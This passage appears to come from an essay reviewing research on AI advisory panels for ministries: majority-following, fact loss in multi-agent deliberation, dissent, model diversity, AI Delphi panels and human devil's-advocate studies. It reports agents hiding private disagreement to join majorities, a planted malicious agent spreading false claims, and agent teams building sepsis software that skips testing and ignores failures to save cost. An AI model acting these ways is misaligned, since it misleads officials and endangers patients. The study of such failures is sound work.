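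The withholding rate can also include changes of mind. It counts every round in which an agent that had privately disagreed with the majority publicly joins it, even if the agent's private answer changed in the same round. In the reasoning models, most of these rounds looked like ordinary changes of mind, because the private answer had also changed and the available evidence favoured the majority. Public answers contradicted private ones mainly in GPT-4o-mini and under the cohesion instruction.

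An official can still use the technique without a theory of what it means for an AI system to believe something. If a system agrees with the others that the small units should close, but recommends keeping them open when asked again in private, its agreement is too unstable to count as support for closing them.

### Facts that disappear on the way to agreement

The hiring task has a right answer, but *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied questions on which people disagree. It examined what happens to the facts of a case when AI systems discuss it. Its test, DelibTrace, uses 710 ethical dilemmas posted on Reddit and 1,044 news stories about public issues. GPT-5 broke each case into short factual statements and marked as critical those whose omission could change the judgment. Human checkers agreed with these labels about 77% of the time.

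Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. The agents discussed the case for three rounds, and the researchers checked which facts still appeared in any agent's answer. In the main tests, every agent in a group was a copy of the same model. In some groups, all agents read one another's answers, while in others a branching tree determined who read whom. The table shows the share of critical facts lost by the end of the discussion.

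| Model | Ethics, all read all | Ethics, tree | News, all read all | News, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | 65% | 68% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 | 23% | 23% | 35% | 38% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 22% | 23% | 28% | 30% |

The agents might have dropped facts simply because they rewrote their answers several times. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 go through three rounds on the news cases without seeing any other agent's answers. It lost 19% of the critical facts, compared with 68% in the full discussion, so most of the loss came from the exchange between agents. As they discussed the cases, the agents' positions also converged, so the official would have seen growing agreement based on fewer and fewer facts.

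The surviving facts tended to be general, while specific details dropped out. In the maternity case, the discussion might keep "closure may lengthen journeys" but lose "the valley road is shut for six weeks each winter". GPT-5 judged that the facts remaining by the last round would give a misleading picture of the issue in 65% of the ethics cases and 58% of the news cases.

Discussion also led to some wrong verdicts. Wan and colleagues took uncontroversial ethical cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After a discussion, the group got 19% of them wrong. This figure overstates the net harm, because the chosen cases had no errors for discussion to correct.

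A panel of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 retained 60% of the critical facts in the news cases, while a panel of three GPT versions retained 36%. Much of this advantage probably came from including two models that lose fewer facts, rather than from the variety of developers. Panels made up of only GPT-4.1, only Gemini or only Qwen retained 53% to 56% on average, depending on which members read each other's output, so the mixed panel did only slightly better than these.

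Wan and colleagues also planted one malicious agent in groups of GPT-4.1. It received a false story based on the news article and argued the opposite position, while the other agents had true facts. False claims appeared in 59% of the groups' final answers, and 37% of the honest agents repeated them. When a false claim had entered early, the group removed it in only 13% of cases. Yet GPT-4.1 recognised every false story when it could compare them with the whole article.

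The groups with a malicious agent kept only 19% of the critical facts. The paper compares this with 46.5% in ordinary discussions, but that figure appears to be for ethics cases. The matching figure for news is 32%, so the damage is smaller but still considerable. A ministry can limit this danger by letting each system check the others' claims against the original documents, because the honest agents failed when they had only fragments.

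### When two advisers outvote the third

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines what to do when discussion leaves AI systems split. The panel had three models from different developers (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), each with a role, such as a rigorous auditor or an intuitive challenger. The models answered 1,754 test questions separately, debated for two rounds and then voted.

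The three AI systems split two to one on 39% of the questions, and the dissenting system was right in about a quarter of those splits. The majority answer was right on 74.3% of all questions. An official who always knew when to side with the dissenting system would have been right on 84.3%, so the most an official could gain was ten percentage points.

Always siding with the dissenter would have lowered accuracy by 19 points. Asking another model to decide also lowered accuracy, by 1.4 points. That model, GPT-4o, read the debates and overruled the majority rightly 70 times and wrongly 94 times. He and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o shares the debaters' blind spots.

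Their own tool, Minority Sentinel, is a small statistical program that relies mostly on how the debate went, such as how often the agents endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the dissenter kept introducing new arguments. It overruled the majority only 48 times and was right 39 times, for a gain of 1.7 points out of the possible ten. This gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose how readily the tool would intervene separately for each set of questions. With one setting for all of them, the gain was 1.1 points. The tool must also be trained on debates whose right answers are known, and a ministry will seldom have many of these.

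In the paper's counts for WinoGrande, one of its six question sets, unanimous answers after a debate were right no more often than majority answers. When all three models agreed, they were right on 152 of 182 questions (84%). Each question has only two possible answers, so when the models split, the majority was right whenever the dissenter was wrong, which happened in 129 of 150 splits (86%). In Kohli's panel, whose members answered separately, unanimous answers were right far more often than contested ones. Debate may have turned some disagreements into agreement without settling them, but one question set is too little to show that this happens generally.

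A one-in-four chance that the dissenter is right is too low to justify overruling the majority, but high enough that the ministry should keep the objection in a minority record and check its main factual claim.

### How strongly agents follow a majority

Agents can follow a majority even when they have no reason to. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had groups of agents choose between two options, neither of which was better. An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), measures how strongly agents are drawn to the more popular option. This tendency depends on the model's abilities and the size of the group, and each model has a critical size beyond which the group no longer reaches a common choice. For some of the most capable models, that size is larger than the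 groups in which humans can typically coordinate. According to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, the agents received no reward for agreeing and no instruction to cooperate.

There was no right answer, so no agent in these groups could be misled, and following the majority was a good way to coordinate. Following the majority becomes a problem when an official wants independent judgment. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that two follow-up papers suggest the same mechanism can lead models to wrong answers.

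A group of agents can settle on an option its members would reject individually. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes experiments by Flint and colleagues in which randomly paired agents earned a reward for choosing the same word. Some groups reliably converged on the word their agents disfavoured when asked alone. Larger groups were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A panel of five may therefore be large enough for this to happen.

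### Nobody in charge of the whole

A ministry might also divide the work by having separate systems estimate travel times, costs and staffing needs. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams organised this way can overlook dangers that a single agent would have dealt with. In one task, a manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model, built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both.

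Teams of agents often sacrificed more patients to save money than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one point for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation.

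The researchers had another Claude model read the work logs to find out why. Team members were less likely than a single agent to run the finished software on real data, so they found fewer of its failures. When they did find one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. In the sepsis task, these differences statistically accounted for about 84% of the gap.

Mutual review didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models a little. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety also failed. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, worked better. Averaged over the five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points, slightly more than the 24-point gap between teams and single agents. The effect was uneven across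 models, however. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, which raised the share by 32 points.

These teams were building something together, whereas an advisory panel answers one question several times. The study also treats the single agent's balance between cost and safety as the right one, which is a value judgment. Its third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, is closer to policy advice. Some of the proposals were for ethically dubious clients, and with Claude Opus 4.1 an independent ethics lead raised the proposals' ethical scores above those of a single agent. If the ministry splits its question among several systems, it should make one official or system responsible for checking whether the complete plan is safe.

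### Instructions and speaking orders with measured support

The best-supported rule about the order of steps is to collect every system's answer before any system sees another's. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, a vote on those first answers usually matched or beat a debate. The official also needs the first answers to tell whether a later consensus reflects independent agreement.

None of these experiments tested who should speak first once discussion begins. In most of them, all agents replied at the same time. The nearest comparison is in DelibTrace, where some groups passed their answers along a chain. With GPT-4.1, the chain lost 64% of the critical facts in the ethics cases, compared with 54% when all agents read each other's answers. With Gemini and Qwen, the difference was at most about two percentage points. Limiting which answers each agent read didn't preserve the facts.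 It is unclear whether letting a junior or dissenting adviser speak first would help.

Mansuri and colleagues found that an instruction to answer honestly, which is easy to add, increased the gain from discussion. Its benefit may be small for newer models. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers made four models fully open by replacing their public answers with their private ones. Only GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion. The public and private answers of the other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already matched. Forcing every agent to state the majority answer removed nearly all the gain in all four models. Avoiding language that rewards agreement, such as "work together to reach a consensus", is therefore more important than adding a line about honesty.

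When Wan and colleagues told agents to be stubborn, the agents kept more varied positions but lost nearly as many facts as before. An official reading such a debate would see disagreement and might not notice how little evidence was left. Assigning different values to different models is another way to keep positions apart, and researchers have tried it on policy questions.

Since the positions and the facts need separate protection, the official could keep a list of facts outside the discussion. Each system would first answer alone and list the evidence for and against its recommendation, with sources. The official would then circulate the combined list without the recommendations and ask each system whether it changes its answer. Wan and colleagues suggest a similar shared record of evidence but have not tested one. In Mansuri and colleagues' experiments, panels that recovered from a wrong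 majority did so when privately held facts reached the whole group, so the idea is worth trying.

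## Experiments on policy questions

When a policy question has no right answer, researchers can't count a panel's errors, so they check whether AI advisers disagree when they should. Suppose the ministry asks one system to judge the closures as a hospital safety officer and another as a resident of a remote valley, and both recommend closure for the same reasons. This would be *artificial consensus*, agreement among AI advisers that were assigned different perspectives and should have disagreed.

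### One model or seven

Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, tested whether using different models reduces artificial consensus. Sela's system, the AI Council, works in three phases:

1. **Debate.** Three agents each defend one of three policy options. They write position papers, criticise the other two options and answer the criticism of their own.
2. **Evaluation.** Seven evaluators read the whole debate and rank the options without seeing one another's rankings. Three have the assigned value of security, and the others have risk tolerance, pragmatism, performance and simplicity.
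3. **Coherence check.** A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, marks how faithfully each evaluator's reasoning follows its assigned value. The marks then serve as weights on the rankings.

One scenario was about how child welfare services should balance keeping families together against keeping children safe. The options were intensive support for families, placement outside the home, and standard practice with large caseloads. Intensive support had an obvious advantage because it offered families the most resources. The other scenario was about how cities should make housing affordable. The options were rent control, looser zoning, and public housing, and none had an obvious advantage.

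Sela ran 60 deliberations for each of two scenarios. For each scenario, 25 deliberations used the same model, Mistral-7B, for every agent, and the other 35 used a different model for each evaluator. All the models were small enough to run on a home computer.

The most popular of three options always gets at least a third of the votes, so a plain top share would make even an evenly divided panel look partly united. Sela therefore used a measure that subtracts this third:

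first-choice concentration = (votes for the top option − N/3) / (N − N/3).

N is the number of evaluators, here seven. A unanimous vote scores 100%, a 5–1–1 split scores 57.1%, and a 3–2–2 split, the most even possible, scores 14.3%.

| Scenario and panel | Concentration | Average votes for top option | Winning option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare, one model | 70.9% | 5.6 of 7 | Intensive support, 25 of 25 runs |
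| Child welfare, seven models | 46.1% | 4.5 of 7 | Intensive support, 32 of 35 runs |
| Housing, one model | 46.0% | 4.5 of 7 | Public housing, 23 of 25 runs |
| Housing, seven models | 22.9% | 3.4 of 7 | Rent control 15, public housing 12, looser zoning 3, ties 5 |

In both scenarios, mixing models took about one vote in seven away from the leading option. This rarely changed the winner in the child welfare scenario, but it made the housing vote closely contested. An official who had asked only Mistral-7B, in seven roles, would have seen public housing win almost every time and might have thought the result was robust.

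### Where the disagreement came from

Weak or erratic reasoning can look like diversity. Seven evaluators voting at random would average a concentration of 28.8%, higher than the mixed panel's 22.9% on housing, so the measure can't distinguish considered positions from guesses.

The votes were too consistent to be pure guesses. On housing, the pragmatism evaluator chose public housing in 91% of runs, while the performance and risk-tolerance evaluators each chose looser zoning in 74%. But the assigned values may not be the cause of this consistency. Each role ran on the same model in every run, and the pragmatism evaluator ran on Mistral-7B, which had chosen public housing almost every time when it played all seven roles. Mistral-7B may favour public housing whatever value it is assigned.

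The three security evaluators were assigned the same value but ran on different models, and they behaved differently. In the child welfare runs, one consistently voted for established methods, while another often drifted into arguments about performance. Sela counts this as evidence that different models bring real diversity. I think it is equally good evidence that some of them didn't follow their instructions. A minister would find it useful to know that advisers who care about security prefer rent control, but not that a particular model does.

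Mistral-7B was also the only model that Sela tested alone, and another might have produced less artificial consensus.

### Faithful reasoning against diversity

The coherence check addresses part of this problem. Claude marked each evaluator's reasoning between 0 and 1, seeing the evaluator's assigned value but not its vote. An evaluator's first choice normally earns two points and its second choice one. Sela multiplied these points by the mark, so a mark of 0.6 reduced a first choice from two points to 1.2.

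This weighting lowered concentration from 46.1% to 40.8% in the child welfare scenario but raised it from 22.9% to 26.6% in the housing scenario. The evidence for the rise is weaker because Sela's statistical test checked only for a decrease. The effect depended on which evaluators reasoned well. On child welfare, the pragmatism and simplicity evaluators had low marks for reasoning (around 0.6) and mostly backed the popular option, so discounting them weakened the majority. On housing, the two evaluators with the highest marks both favoured looser zoning, so the weighting reduced the influence of the others, whose votes provided most of the variety.

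Any system that weights advice by the quality of its reasoning can run into this conflict. If a weak model happens to represent residents of remote valleys, their position counts for less, even if it is no weaker than the others.

The weights also changed the winner in 19 of the 35 housing runs, so one model's scores for the others' reasoning decided the outcome in more than half of them. A second judge, GPT-5.2, gave similar scores, but the two judges could share a bias. Sela notes that reasoning may score well just because an option's vocabulary matches the value, as "stability" matches security.

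Sela recommends reporting the results with and without weights. An official could also treat a low mark as a reason to run that role again on a better model, which would keep the position in the comparison. This would mean many reruns, because among pairs of values that ought to conflict, both sides reasoned faithfully and disagreed in only 34% of cases.

### AI versions of the Delphi method

The Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, collects expert judgements in repeated anonymous rounds. After each round, a facilitator circulates a summary of the estimates and reasons, and the experts revise their answers. Sela tried three versions of it before settling on the coherence check, and all three failed:

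- When evaluators read summaries of everyone's critiques, they switched to whichever option had escaped criticism, typically one that none of them had originally supported.
- When they read only the critique from an evaluator with an opposing value, that one argument was often enough to overturn their position. A second round made matters worse.
- When they reread their own reasoning to check it against their assigned value, none of them changed its vote in ten test runs.

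Sela concludes that models of this size either keep their position or abandon it entirely, and can't consider an objection and then reject it. Stronger models probably can.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, to estimate risks. Five AI panellists, with roles such as malware analyst and compliance officer, estimated how much AI would help ransomware attackers. In the first round, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while estimates from the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After a round of feedback, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4.

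An official who saw only the final round of a one-model Delphi would therefore think the experts nearly all agreed. Lorenz and Fritz consider the spread in the first round, and any disagreement between models, better signs of uncertainty. Even these signs may understate it, since two panels of human experts differed by an average of 16.6 points on a related set of questions.

Some earlier AI Delphi studies relied only on assigned roles to make their panellists differ. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), copies of one small model, GPT-4o-mini, played 50 experts in 40 roles. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) ended after a fixed number of rounds instead of waiting for consensus. That seems wise, because copies of one model tend to reach consensus whether or not the evidence supports it.

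### Different emphasis, same mistakes

Officials also use AI systems to find out what a policy document contains. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models the same detailed checklist and asked them to score documents on five dimensions: national security, safety, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The documents came from a collection of 91 laws, orders and proposals, mostly about AI.

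The models mostly agreed on a document's main subject but differed on its secondary ones. *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Grok typically put more than 70% of its weight on a single dimension. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognise that a policy had several goals. For example, all three classed a since-revoked US rule on access to advanced AI as a national security policy. With the checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements, which Grok missed.

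A broader reading of a document isn't always better. Carvão and colleagues compared the models with a reference tool that measures how closely a document's wording resembles each item on the checklist. The tool gives the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, 41 points for antitrust and 41 for national security. A model that put nearly all its weight on antitrust would describe the law far better. The researchers themselves say the tool's more even scores don't make it superior.

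The researchers then examined 883 more documents and report that the contrast between broad and narrow readings held. Their chart for this larger set compares only GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 with the reference tool, and counts only each document's main category, so it can't confirm the finding about Grok. The researchers also describe Kimi as broad in one account but prone to scores of zero in the other, so an official shouldn't rely on such labels when choosing a panel.

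Models that differ in which considerations they select and how heavily they weigh them can still share factual errors. Suppose three systems summarise a report on small maternity units, and one stresses staffing, another travel and the third cost. The minister would seem to have three distinct sources of advice, but all three summaries might repeat the report's outdated death rate.

The briefing in Lorenz and Fritz's study stated that 30% of ransomware victims pay, and put the payment at $550,000 for those who do. When asked about the size of the payment, four of the five panellists on GPT-5.1 and four of the five on Claude multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, which put both panels well below the human experts. The wording was ambiguous, and once the researchers clarified it, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. An official who compared only the two models would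 have seen them agree. The researchers found the problem by comparing the models with people and then reading the models' reasons.

### Agents that represent members of the public

A ministry might want AI agents to speak for the people its decision affects. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an agent interviews a person and then argues for that person in a group of five. Another model drafts the policy and revises it after each round. In most of the experiments, language models also played the people being interviewed.

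When 1,000 groups of simulated people wrote rules for teams of AI agents, the members agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Of the resulting policies, 916 required human approval for some actions, but only 35 protected an agent that reported a problem. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, but also in 69% of other groups' policies. Much of their satisfaction evidently came from rules that nearly every group wrote.

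The researchers therefore switched to a task with unavoidable trade-offs, in which each group divided a budget among four priorities. Their results on speaking order, instructions and model choice come from this task, so they concern the division of money and not the wording of a policy. The researchers measured an agent's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one its client had wanted:

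similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets.

If a client wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

In 6,000 discussions among agents that all ran on Google's Gemini models, the average similarity between clients and their groups was 75.0. It was 68.8 when the researchers compared clients with groups that had discussed the same topic without their representatives, so having a representative raised similarity by about 6.2 points.

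| Change to one agent | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Speaks last in each round instead of first | 1.8 points |
| Writes ten more words per message | 0.4 points |
| Is one step less cooperative, on a ten-step scale | 0.3 points |
| States the client's preferences in numbers | 2.5 points |
| Exaggerates those numbers | 2.1 points |
| Runs on the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 points |

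Speaking last increased a client's influence by more than a quarter as much as being represented at all. If the effect of length is steady, writing 100 words per message instead of five would increase it by more than half as much as being represented. Telling an agent to argue more analytically had no detectable effect. A parallel experiment with five developers' models showed the same pattern but a wider gap between models. Clients of Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and clients of Mistral Large the least.

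A ministry that used such agents would need to set a fixed length for messages and rotate the speaking order. The first speaker had the least influence here, which counts against the idea that speaking first best protects a dissenting adviser. But the last speaker spoke just before the next draft, so a discussion without running drafts might work differently.

Anthis and colleagues also had 746 people try three processes. On a ten-point scale, their average satisfaction was 7.6 when they joined the agents' discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Many people evidently accept being represented by an agent, but their satisfaction doesn't show that agents can stand in for the public.

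Other evidence suggests that they can't yet do so. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compared models' choices between pairs of policy proposals with those of Chilean adults. The models matched 53% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple prediction based on each proposal's general popularity did better than the models. *DOCKET* (2026) compared AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with those that people had submitted. People concentrated on a few provisions, whereas the models spread their attention evenly, whatever their size or assigned persona. Only 21% to 33% of the models' claims addressed a point that a real commenter had raised. Some of the extra points may be worth reading, but a ministry that relied on the models would not learn which parts of its plan people care about most.

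### Stronger models and real decisions

Sela's experiment leaves open whether mixing models would help as much if the models were stronger. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) draws on 1,980 discussions among five agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, using 11 configurations of leading models. The agents rated statements about the topic and ranked policy options before and after each discussion. Their starting positions were only about a third as varied as those of the human participants. Discussion brought the people's views closer together but moved the agents' views further apart. Giving the agents personas did not reproduce the human pattern. Flechtner judges that using different model families adds only minor differences.

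This is hard to reconcile with Sela's large effect, though the two studies measured different things. Sela counted models' first choices, which can differ when options are closely matched, even if the models weigh them only slightly differently. The same slight difference would have little effect across the dozens of ratings that Flechtner used. Sela also compared AI panels only with one another, so a mixed panel could be far more varied than a single model and still much less varied than the public.

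Mixing models may also add options, but the evidence is thin. In a small early study, *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) removed the recommendations from ten Chinese papers on social security and had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o write new ones. Three experts ranked all the versions without knowing their source. DeepSeek-R1 came first on nine papers and GPT-4o last on nine, with the human researchers usually in between. One author works for an AI company, and DeepSeek-R1 had itself condensed the human recommendations into bullet points, which other experts checked. The proposals' content is more informative than the ranking. On insurance for delivery workers, DeepSeek-R1 offered incentives and a timetable that the researchers had not included, but left out their proposal for a longer minimum contribution period.

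For now, the clearest benefit of a mixed panel on a question of value is that it shows officials when a single system's recommendation partly reflects the choice of system, because the preferred option changes with the model. To find out whether the assigned values matter too, the ministry could have every model evaluate the closures from every perspective. If one model favours closure in all its roles, the preference comes from the model rather than the assigned values. If most models favour closure when told to put safety first and oppose it when told to represent remote valleys, the minister has learned something about the trade-off between safety and the valleys' interests.

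Sela did not run this test or compare the mixed panel with one leading model playing all seven roles. None of these studies followed a real decision. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that shows decision-makers each affected group's position and the reasons for it, instead of a single consensus. Whether seeing this would change or improve a minister's decision depends on how people respond to dissent.

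## Experiments with human groups that hear dissent

The minister's briefing may include a good objection to closing the small maternity units, but the objection helps only if the people at the meeting take it seriously. Psychologists have studied for decades how groups handle disagreement, and since 2024 several research teams have tested whether adding AI objectors to human discussions improves decisions.

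### Facts that only one person knows

Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first hidden-profile experiment in 1985. Groups of four had to choose the best of several options. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose correctly, but only 18% did when the researchers divided the facts so that no member could identify the best option alone. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports these figures and lists several later experiments that found the same thing.

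One cause is that groups start bargaining over members' preferences before they have compared what they know. Another is that discussion favours facts everyone already has, partly because more people can mention them. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact known to one comes up 30% of the time. At the ministry, everyone may have read the headline death rates, but perhaps only one official knows that the valley road closes in winter. Members are also more likely to mention facts that support their own preference.

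Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help groups find the best option. In some groups, all four members received facts that favoured the same wrong option. In others, two members received facts that favoured one wrong option and two received facts that favoured another. The divided groups found the best option 12% of the time and the united groups 24%, so there was no sign that disagreement helped.

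Schulz-Hardt and colleagues ran another experiment with 135 groups of three, who chose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the right candidate. Groups that disagreed chose the right one significantly more often, even if every member had started with a wrong preference, and they did better still if one member had favoured the right candidate from the start. One dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split. The groups that disagreed seem to have done better mainly because they discussed the case more intensively.

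A dissenter can therefore be useful even when wrong, because arguing leads members to share facts they would otherwise not mention. As with AI agents, this works only if somebody in the group has the facts.

### Devil's advocates and rival plans

Management researchers have mostly studied two ways to create disagreement deliberately. In the first, a devil's advocate attacks the favoured plan. In the second, *dialectical inquiry*, a group builds two opposed plans from contrary assumptions and debates them before settling on a final one. For the maternity units, one team might plan closures, assuming that large hospitals are safer, while the other might plan to keep the units open, assuming that longer journeys would cancel the benefit.

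In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy with groups that talked until they reached consensus. Both methods produced better recommendations than consensus, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the result.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, followed middle managers as they gained experience with the three methods. The two conflict methods again led to significantly better decisions than consensus, this time with no difference between them. Members of the conflict groups reconsidered their own assumptions more but accepted their group's decision less, which is a real drawback for a ministry that needs its staff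 to carry out its decisions. Practice with any of the methods improved decisions and members' reactions and saved time, so a single trial may understate how well structured dissent works once people are used to it.

The benefit seems to come from making better use of the group's members. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using either conflict method produced significantly better recommendations than their average member did alone.

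The evidence on which method is better is mixed. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the opposite of the 1986 result in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. Among 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to make a plan. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers played a business game, and dialectical inquiry left them better placed for the long term than either alternative. They also found it the most satisfying method, contrary to earlier studies. Whether a group uses one of the two methods probably matters more than which one it uses.

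The most relevant comparison for AI advice is with groups that receive an expert's recommendation and no challenge to it. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise past research as showing that both methods improve on this approach. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews for the same conclusion, including Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, but they caution that some of the improvement may come from the structure these methods give the discussion. A ministry might get part of the benefit just by making its staff write down the assumptions behind the closures.

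### Whether the objector has to mean it

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that a devil's advocate is a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that tested this. Each participant considered a compensation case with other people whose messages the researchers had written in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In the dissent conditions, another person argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The arguments were identical, so only the dissenter's apparent sincerity differed.

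In an early study where participants listed their thoughts about a case, the devil's advocate mostly led people to find more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared the number and quality of the solutions that people produced. They tested three kinds of advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real view was unknown. Authentic dissent, from someone who held the minority view and had not been assigned to argue it, worked better than all three, even the advocate who agreed with the assigned position.

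In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. She also stresses that a majority gets its power from unanimity, so one challenger can free others to speak even if the challenger is wrong.

In a 2002 study, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups disagreed from the start and others did not, and some also used a devil's advocate. The researchers then checked whether the groups mainly sought information that supported their favoured option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did.

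These results are compatible with the management studies, because a devil's advocate can be better than no challenge and still be worse than a sincere dissenter. Nemeth's experiments also measured the thinking of individuals, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that people may be affected differently when they read a dissenting view by themselves than when they debate it in a group.

### What kind of dissent an AI system can supply

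When an AI system has been told to object, its dissent is assigned. It would have objected to any recommendation, so only the content of its objection can be evidence that closing the units is a mistake, for example if it cites a travel time that someone can check.

If the ministry instead asks five systems the same neutral question and one recommends keeping the units open, the disagreement is itself evidence, because nobody asked for it. In Kohli's panel, for example, the majority was right much less often when at least one model dissented. In the way that matters most to the official, such disagreement resembles authentic dissent, whether or not the system believes anything. However, the experiments on withholding showed that a system may drop its objection once it sees the others' answers, so the official needs to collect every answer before sharing any of them.

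Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, suggest that a language model could present genuine opposing viewpoints without putting any person's standing at risk. The point about standing is persuasive, since people who play devil's advocate may worry about being disliked. It is doubtful that the viewpoints would be genuine, because the researchers instructed their model to object. Nemeth's comparison would be easy to repeat with AI by giving everyone the same objection and telling only half of them that the system had raised it unprompted.

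### An AI that argues against another AI

Chiang and colleagues asked 350 people in 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person first predicted alone. The group then saw a prediction from an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case and voted. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with relatively few prior offences out of RiskComp's training data. RiskComp was right about 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment and 62.5% of the others.

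Some groups had no objector. The rest had one of four types, all running on GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. The objector challenged either RiskComp or the group's majority, and it either opened the discussion with three short criticisms or took part throughout.

Of the four objectors tested, only the one that argued against RiskComp's prediction throughout the discussion significantly raised accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points. The 95% interval, 0.002 to 0.269, barely excluded zero, and one such result in four tests could easily be luck. This objector also did not significantly reduce how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. Most of the gain came from kinds of defendants the AI had seen before, but a ministry would most want help with the unfamiliar kind.

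People did not enjoy the process. Members of groups with the most effective objector rated their own performance lowest, and rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups with no objector. Some objectors repeated themselves or kept asking about facts that were not in the file, and some groups began to ignore or mock them. The study did not measure how safe people with a minority view felt.

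### Groups with one junior member

In many organisations, the person who objects also has the least power. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, studied this with 48 people in South Korea, split into 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group chose an employee to promote and a company to hire. The seniors' instructions favoured a safe choice, while the junior's favoured a bold one. The seniors could also decide whether the junior deserved a bonus. Each group made one decision without AI and one in which GPT-4o questioned the emerging consensus after about every eight messages.

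Satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.3 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale, and from 4.1 to 5.0 among the juniors. Psychological safety, the sense that one can disagree without being punished, did not change significantly. The study did not objectively measure whether the decisions were better.

A larger study, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), added a way to protect the junior. Its 96 participants were split into 24 groups, and each group made one decision without AI and one with an AI that raised counterarguments. In half the groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they could not tell which of the AI's objections came from a person.

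| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | Counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
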